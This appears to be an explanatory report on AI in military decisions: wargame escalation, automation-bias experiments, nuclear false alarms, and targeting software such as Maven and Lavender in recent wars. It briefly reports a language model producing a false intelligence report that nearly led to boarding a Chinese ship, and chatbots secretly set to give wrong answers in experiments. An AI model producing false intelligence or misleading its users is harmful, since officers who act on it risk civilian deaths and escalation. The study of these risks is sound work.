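Fixed options have a smaller effect than one might expect. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers. Across all topics, they mostly used it to combine existing options or attach conditions. Letting models write their own moves creates another problem, because someone has to decide what each move achieves. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that if a language model does this too, its wording determines both what a player attempts and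 what happens next. Escalation could then come from the model that decides the outcomes. Payne avoided this by calculating results with fixed rules.

The way a simulated war usually ends also depends on how the simulation is designed. Every one of Payne's games produced a winner, but decisive victories were rare in the simulations described in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. Those simulations most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, and any nuclear strikes were usually limited. Most of Payne's games also stopped short of all-out war, so both sets of results indicate that nuclear use by a model does not normally escalate that far.

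Realism is a harder problem, and running more games will not solve it. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models were apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation, and there is no historical record of a future crisis over Taiwan for them to follow. Software in a real headquarters would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, which could change its answers as much as switching to Japanese did. Matlin would therefore bar games that use language models from informing military plans unless they have a safety case that outsiders can audit. Matlin would instead use the games to find faults in models that might influence decisions.

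Such tests would still miss a more ordinary route to escalation, which is false intelligence. The analyst whose report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship used a language model to produce intelligence, not to decide whether to fight. A model that recommended restraint in every benchmark scenario could have written the same false report.

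## When do people accept a machine's wrong advice?

The false report about the Chinese ship was dangerous only because people believed it. Automation bias causes errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right, can do just as much harm. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the correct identification from the ship's computer.

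Errors of omission are easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7 percent more prescribing errors than people working without it. They also acted on false warnings. The software cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent when it was correct and increased them by 86.6 percent when it was incorrect. In a military crisis, software that flags every hostile move but no signs of restraint could cause officers to miss those signs, if they stop looking for what it doesn't flag.

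### A baseline from nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten timed rounds. In each, they gave an answer and then usually received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

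Participants who received advice changed their answers 23 percent of the time. For AI advice, the rate depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a little more and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

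The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a low rate could mean either good judgment or a refusal to take good advice. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. People also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested.

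### Cadets and civilians

The 2026 study casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's view that there was no reason for the public to perform differently from the junior military personnel who identify aircraft. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

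Participants had 10 seconds to identify an aircraft in the easier rounds and 7 seconds in the harder ones. In the harder rounds, one identifying feature was also completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice by eye. The main comparison therefore uses only easier rounds with AI advice:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
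| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures are higher because they leave out trials with correct advice, where nobody could make this error. Cadets followed wrong advice 20 times, which is 3.9 percent of all 516 trials but nearly 8 percent of the roughly 258 trials with wrong advice. Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI accounts for the rest of the difference. The adjusted figures are the better guide to how often people will follow wrong advice.

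The last row seems to show strong algorithm aversion in both groups. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept correct advice. But the number of trials suggests that they counted every easier round with AI advice, including rounds where the participant's first answer already matched the advice. A participant who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

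Practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often people rejected right advice that would have corrected a mistake. Cadets were right 77 percent of the time in practice. At that rate, they would have needed no correction in about 199 of their 258 trials with right advice, leaving about 59 where the advice would have corrected a mistake. They rejected it in about 30 of those, or half. For civilians, who scored 52 percent in practice, the same calculation gives a rejection rate of about 80 percent. Cadets may therefore have been better at accepting right advice as well as at resisting wrong advice. These estimates are uncertain because the practice rounds were untimed, and people probably did worse against the clock.

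A score of 52 percent is barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Some of the gap between the groups could reflect skill at recognising aircraft rather than attitudes to AI. But cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told it was well tested and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This habit is sensible if the descriptions are accurate. In the experiment they had no connection with whether the advice was right, and a military that oversold its software would mislead officers who trusted its description.

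The study has several other limits. The surveys took place in 2022 and 2025, and chatbots came into everyday use in between. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did were students completing a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

### What time pressure does

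In both aircraft studies, the shorter time limit always came with a hidden feature, so neither study can isolate the effect of time. In the nine-country survey, people with AI advice changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but either the shorter limit or the hidden feature could be the cause. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to test time pressure because they considered its effect well established. No published military experiment appears to vary time alone, so the evidence on its effect comes from civilian tasks.

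The clearest effect of time pressure appears in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien, and some were randomly assigned to work against a timer. When the AI's recommendation was on the screen from the start, people followed wrong recommendations 41 percent of the time without a timer and 59 percent with one. The increase was smaller, from 36 to 44 percent, among people who had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation.

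Relying on the AI was reasonable overall. When people could see its recommendation, the timer cut the average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41, while accuracy fell only from 77 to 74 percent. Among people without AI, accuracy fell from 66 to 51 percent. But under time pressure, people caught fewer of the AI's errors.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which each person worked both with and without a timer, found no significant increase in overreliance. People who worked with the timer first kept up much the same pace after it was removed. If officers behave similarly, a calm period after a rushed one may not be enough to restore careful review.

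Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found no such effect of time pressure on accepting wrong advice. They gave 485 people reasoning questions and an optional chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to answer some questions wrongly. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 74.6 percent of the time with no time limit and 72.3 percent with 30 seconds per question. The two studies' results may differ because asking a chatbot takes time, whereas the advice about the aliens was already on the screen. People in a hurry probably choose the fastest way to get an answer, which is to accept the recommendation when a military display opens with one.

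Both studies used members of the public, whereas *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI two weeks later, with a 10-second countdown for half of the images each time. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. They recorded automation bias when an expert had been correct alone but was wrong when given AI advice that was also wrong.

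Automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 estimates, or about 7 percent, both with and without the countdown. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse. In the affected cases, the average estimate was 19.4 percentage points from the truth without the countdown and 27.8 with it. The experts' average reliance on the AI also rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure).

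The increase in reliance was statistically significant, but the finding about worse effects is much less certain. It compares two groups of only 19 cases, and errors varied so widely within each group that the difference could easily be chance. The study also had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the 7 percent may be experts who would have changed their minds anyway. Rosbach and colleagues add that pathologists usually feel rushed by the number of cases rather than by a countdown. Staff facing a backlog of proposed targets are also rushed by the number of cases.

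In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people viewed two photographs for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw the decision of a system they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time. The system's advice improved accuracy most when participants had seen the faces for only two seconds, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell at every duration. The study limited how long people could look, not how long they could take to decide, so it is better evidence about officers who have seen too little than about those who must decide quickly.

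*Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on tools. The three by Swaroop, Hua and Rosbach and their respective colleagues support this claim, but of these, only the alien-puzzle study clearly shows that hurried people accept wrong advice more often.

Three of the seven papers, by Swaroop, Hua and Rosbach and their colleagues, support the claim that people rely more on a machine when hurried. But only the experiment with alien puzzles clearly shows that hurried people accept wrong advice more often.

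People can rely more on a machine and still use its advice poorly. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that people under time pressure were less likely to correct their mistakes when the advice was right, and less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure increased missed targets by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. An officer searching for reasons to doubt an alarm might miss them in the same way.

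In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also more likely to reject right advice. Participants facing higher stakes took longer but tended to defer more to wrong advice, though this difference was not statistically significant. The seriousness of a military decision may therefore not be enough to make people check the software properly.

### Why better software may get less scrutiny

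Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that checking accurate software rarely turns up an error. A reviewer may check for weeks and find nothing if the software is wrong once in a thousand cases rather than once in ten.

People can quickly come to trust a machine's advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, though their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

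More accurate software can reduce the number of errors that get through, even if reviewers trust it more. Suppose one program makes ten errors in 100 cases and a wary reviewer accepts 40 percent of them, so four get through. A better program makes two errors and a trusting reviewer accepts 90 percent of them, so about two get through. But if conditions change and accuracy falls to 25 percent, as it did in the Air Force test, each reviewer faces 75 errors. At the same acceptance rates, the wary reviewer lets 30 through and the trusting one about 68. These rates are invented, but they show how a good peacetime record could lead a headquarters to accept more wrong advice in an unfamiliar crisis.

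Explaining the software to its users may not stop them from accepting its wrong advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an aid's recommended manoeuvre 75 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. Showing them how the aid worked did not significantly change how often they followed its wrong recommendations.

### What training changes

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes working with AI, helps to explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians. That is plausible, but the academy selects its students, so the cadets may have differed from the civilians before they arrived. Once the researchers accounted for being a cadet, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. If training did make the difference, the reason may be something other than knowledge of AI,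 such as practice in making decisions.

Another experiment by Shaw and Nave provides stronger evidence. They randomly assigned 450 people to a control group or to a group that received small payments for correct answers and immediate feedback on each answer. People given payments and feedback rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92 percent of the time compared with 88, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of payments.

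Officers seldom get such feedback in a real crisis, because they may not learn for days whether a warning was false. Exercises could provide it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting errors in an AI system's output to see whether its users notice. In its hypothetical military example, commanders who found a common weakness might introduce a checklist for reviewing AI threat assessments. The paper does not test whether drills work, but they would give officers experience of catching a machine's mistakes before a real decision depends on doing so.

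Training can do little if the rules require staff to trust a machine too much. Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias from procedures that require staff to accept a machine's output, and they regard such procedures as a failure by senior commanders. They think early reports that Lavender's users had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They also think the 'system's use in Gaza reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, making reviewers more sceptical would have changed little unless their orders also changed.

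## What do real incidents show, from Cold War alarms to the Iran war of 2026?

In an experiment, researchers know which advice was wrong because they planted it. After a real incident, investigators have to work out from recordings and interviews what the machine displayed, how long people had and why they believed it or not. These five cases all predate the military use of modern machine learning:

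| Incident | Time available | What the machine displayed | What people did | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear warning, 9 November 1979 | Six to eight minutes until officers ruled out an attack | A massive Soviet missile attack | Alerted missile crews, launched fighters, checked the sensors | Test data in a live computer |
| US nuclear warning, 3 June 1980 | A few minutes | Missile launches, in numbers that kept changing | Started bomber engines, checked the sensors | A failed computer chip |
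| Soviet nuclear warning, 26 September 1983 | A few minutes | Five American missiles, one after another | Petrov reported a false alarm | Sunlight on clouds |
| USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Took it for an attacking fighter and shot it down | Stress and expectation |
| Patriot battery and British Tornado, 23 March 2003 | About one minute | An incoming anti-radar missile | Shot it down | Broad classification rules and a failed identification signal |

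### The nuclear false alarms

The false attack of November 1979 was convincing because it came from a test scenario. The General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, explained in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had entered a live computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). The same attack appeared at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. All three displays relied on the same computer, so their agreement was not evidence of a real attack. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none had detected a missile. NORAD later built a separate site for testing software.

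The alarm of June 1980 was less believable because the number of missiles kept changing and different headquarters had different numbers on their screens. NORAD's computer constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages formatted as attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos. The same chip caused a second alarm three days later. Engineers then changed the test messages so that they did not look like attack warnings and a similar fault could not cause a false alarm.

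Petrov had less evidence to check his alarm against. The software rated the alarm's reliability as "highest", and ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. He told the BBC in 2013 that no rule limited how long he could think, though he knew that every second of delay left his superiors less time. He thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false. The satellite system was new, and he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date.

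That reasoning would have failed in 1979, when the screens showed the kind of all-out attack that officers expected. Petrov's importance is also disputed. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, argues that Soviet leaders would have wanted more evidence than a satellite alarm before launching. If so, Petrov removed one source of danger but was not the last barrier to nuclear war.

All three alarms support having independent sensors and enough time to consult them. They are weaker evidence about AI, because two of the errors were crude enough to look odd. A machine-learning system may make errors that look normal, as the test data did in 1979.

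### What the Vincennes crew saw

The official inquiry into the Vincennes incident, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty in 1988, found that the ship's Aegis combat system, which linked its radar, computers and weapons, never identified the aircraft as an airliner. This conflicts with the account of Kahn and colleagues, who describe the crew as rejecting their computer's correct identification. The crew had labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as they did with any unidentified aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military shared with civilian airlines. But Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code.

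The crew were in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time. One operator briefly saw a code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still set to pick up signals from the airfield. Someone called out "F-14", and others began to report that the approaching aircraft was descending towards the ship. The crew checked the airline timetable but missed Iran Air Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. Captain Will Rogers fired 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat, and all 290 people on board died.

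Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. But the system's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings on small screens during a battle. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, had much of the same information and judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

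The case therefore suggests that correct data do not help if people have to interpret them under fire when they already expect an attack. It is a poor example of algorithm aversion, since the computer gave no advice to reject. The case also suggests that such mistakes do not always lead to escalation. Many Iranians believed that the United States had shot down the airliner on purpose, but Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later. Some historians think its leaders did so partly because they feared the United States was about to join the war.

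### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, the crew of a Patriot air-defence battery trusted a mistaken classification by its software and shot down a returning Tornado jet, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile because of its speed and angle of descent. The crew fired because they believed they were about to be hit. The classification rules were broad enough to cover many kinds of missile, far more than Iraq was likely to use, and the jet's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited its contact with other units. The crew had been trained mainly to recognise generic threats, not to identify false alarms.

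The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. This is unusually direct evidence that a short delay could have prevented a death. However, the board knew there was no missile, and a crew that waited while a real one approached might have lost its radar and been killed.

Commanders then tried to add a human step, but it failed within two weeks. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby, so that someone had to ready them before they could fire. On 2 April, a false ballistic missile appeared on the screens, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare to fire. Because the system was still in automatic mode, readying the launchers let it fire at once, and it killed an American F/A-18 pilot.

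The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. During the campaign, Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. Several Patriot batteries might observe each flight, so even a very low error rate was likely to produce some false targets.

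In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the unit had moved and had not realigned its radar, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from a different direction. The operator could not reach his superiors and, according to an Iranian general, had ten seconds to decide. Canada and other countries disputed parts of Iran's account, but the account fits the pattern of a small technical error becoming deadly because people expected an attack.

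### How fast Maven works

Modern targeting software shows people far more possible targets. The US military's Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built, combines radar, satellite and drone images with intercepted communications. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven also identified which American unit was best placed to hit a target and suggested how to attack, including which munitions to use. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Maven ran Anthropic's Claude model during the Iran war.

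The best-known staffing figures come from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The CSET report *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven could match the output of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. At that rate, each member of a 20-person team would make one decision every 72 seconds. Katrina Manson's 2024 Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* reported that one officer could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. It also reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow.

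Those figures are older than the software used in Iran, and the recognition rates have probably improved since. They are still useful because they show that the army wanted the system to deliver much higher output with far fewer people.

The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After the first day, they averaged about 400 a day. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets.

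Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours works out to less than a minute and a half per target, but reviewers may have spent longer on each one, because militaries can prepare the target list for the first day of a war long in advance and many people can work on it at once. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time for review was exceedingly small. He may be right, but no published record gives the review time for the targets in Iran.

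### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

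The missile was almost certainly American. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, cited an official who said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that Cooper told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires, and American officials did not answer the mission's requests.

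The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the base's perimeter but was walled off between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. The school also had its own website. In May, Cooper still described the site as an active cruise missile base, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters.

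The explanation for the mistake is less certain and comes from unnamed officials. A CNN report carried by KEYT attributed the strike at least partly to outdated intelligence that treated the school as part of the base. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the targeting staff missed the note because the military's systems did not share information. These accounts fit the satellite images well, but the images cannot show what was in the American files.

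Three of CNN's sources also said that officials had skipped repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The software used to develop targets had built-in alerts for this. If this account is accurate, the usual complaint about over-reliance on AI is partly backwards, because staff ignored the machine's warnings in order to move faster. A more accurate alert might have made no difference.

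Nobody has publicly established whether AI selected the school. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon this question in March. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI or other data-processing software was to blame. It also reported that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir has an interest in that conclusion, but no published evidence contradicts it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported.

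The Pentagon's investigation could answer much of this. CNN reported that investigators submitted their findings to Cooper's command in April, and an official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In early July, AP (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings. In *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported further pressure from Congress that month. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

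A similar mistake happened long before Maven, in May 1999, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that his agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but had used a flawed method to locate it. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. Outdated records can therefore lead to civilian deaths even when no AI is involved. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied existing practice.

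The Belgrade bombing is also better evidence about escalation than Minab is. The strike on the school came after leaders had chosen war, and no one has shown that it made that war worse. The embassy in Belgrade belonged to China, a nuclear power that was not fighting. After the strike, crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military contacts with Washington. Many Chinese people never believed that the bombing was an accident. The two governments had weeks to send envoys, explain and arrange compensation, and they would not have that much time in a fast-moving war.

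Summers describes a British check that might catch such a target. A legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise, given how allies and other countries might react. The policy question has no fixed rule, so it is harder to automate and easier to skip when staff are rushed.

### The dispute over Lavender

Settling how long Israeli officers spent on each of Lavender's targets would also require unpublished records. The claim of about 20 seconds per person comes from an anonymous source in a 2024 investigation by +972 and Local Call, which interviewed six intelligence officers. At one point Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. If it was wrong in 10 percent of cases, as the officers said, about 3,700 of them were marked by mistake.

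The Israeli military denied this account. It told The Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt that reviewers had only seconds to check each target.

Both accounts could be correct, because the military was describing its procedures and the officers were describing what they did in the first weeks of the war. An officer might spend 20 seconds confirming a name that other analysts had already examined, or the rules might require an examination that nobody had time for. The officers used the system and their testimony is detailed, so it is strong evidence that very short reviews took place, but six people are too few to establish how common those reviews were. Time-stamped records of when reviewers opened and approved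 each file would settle most of the argument, but Israel has not published any.

### Did AI increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian casualties, looked for an effect across the whole campaign of American strikes in Somalia, where Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017. It published the analysis, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), in November 2026. The subtitle makes the cautious claim that there is no evidence the software reduced harm. The Intercept, which co-published the article, chose a stronger headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which readers could easily take to mean that AI caused the rise.

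The analysis cannot establish that. President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number the year before. Nearly all of that year had passed before Maven reached Somalia. If strikes triple and the average number of civilians killed per strike stays the same, civilian deaths also triple, whatever software the analysts use.

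Comparing deaths per strike would account for the number of strikes but not for the looser rules, which may have permitted riskier strikes. The counts are also uncertain, and a trend could look quite different depending on which disputed deaths a researcher includes. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars had found between 71 and 139 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while the American military admitted to two.

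To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would have to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. The military has the information to do this, but Shabibi notes that even the number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria is classified. His analysis is much more useful as a reply to people who claim that AI has made strikes safer, because they have not published evidence for their claim either and are more likely to have access to it.

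Shabibi also describes a strike in which the software's role is clearer. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. They had pointed most of their surveillance at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and badly wounded a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

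If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in judging what the vehicle was doing there. Software that detects more objects gives people more of these judgments to make, and during a raid they may have only moments for each.

### Which near misses people remember

There were far more false nuclear alarms than the famous ones. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that NORAD officers held 147 conferences in the 18 months to June 1980 to evaluate whether a signal might be a threat. They also held 3,703 routine conferences, or nearly seven a day. People remember a few of these alarms because bombers started their engines or the press found out.

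The famous false alarms alone are very weak evidence of how often the ordinary checks work. Five are especially well known: November 1979, two in June 1980, Petrov's in 1983, and one in January 1995, when Russian officers briefly thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile. None led to a nuclear launch. If these were five independent trials, the record would be compatible with a chance of launch as high as 45 percent per alarm, at the 95 percent confidence level. With the 147 evaluations, the limit falls to about 2 percent. Neither number is a good estimate of the danger, because most of the 147 were minor and none happened in a crisis as tense as that of October 1962.

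Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction. Governments rarely publish their own near misses, and the public knows much less about Soviet and Chinese alarms than about American ones. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026 is the closest a language model is known to have come to causing a confrontation between nuclear powers, and it became public only because four people spoke anonymously to CNN. Other such cases may remain unreported. Software has probably also corrected tired officers' mistakes, and those cases are even less likely to be reported.

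Memory also changes the details. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, wrote in his 1996 memoir that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which matches the alarm of November 1979, but that alarm happened mid-morning. The alarm that came at night was in June 1980 and was caused by a failed chip.

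## Would slowing decisions on purpose help?

Officers resolved the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking with the sensor stations, which took a few minutes. Pacing means setting the tempo of a human-machine process so that people have time for such checks. A military can have officers judge the evidence before they see the machine's advice, set a minimum review time, or require a second source or more reviewers. It can also cap the number of recommendations per hour, or halt automatic exchanges when they speed up. Most of the experiments come from medicine and office work, so they are better evidence about how people treat a machine's advice than about how a headquarters would behave in a crisis.

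### Judging the evidence before seeing the advice

Suppose software concludes that a foreign ship is carrying weapons parts. Before the software displays its conclusion, an analyst opens the underlying images and intercepted messages and records a verdict, with a level of confidence. If the two verdicts differ, the analyst has to explain why before the report goes further, and the system keeps both so that a superior can compare them.

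Talbert proposes a lighter version for targeting. Analysts would see the recommendation immediately, but they would see its confidence score only after recording a judgment. Whoever authorises a strike would also have to state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria at that moment. This is quicker, but analysts still see the machine's answer before they record their own.

That order matters even for professionals. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Some gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's from the start. Everyone answered each case twice, so neither group had more chances to reconsider. When the AI was wrong, both doctors and members of the public did worse if they had seen its suggestion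 first. Xu says in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, at Xu's university, that doctors deferred especially strongly when a language model's written explanation came first.

Judging first takes time, however, and it can backfire when there is very little. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and the researchers varied when they could use a chatbot. These are the average essay scores:

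| When the chatbot was available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
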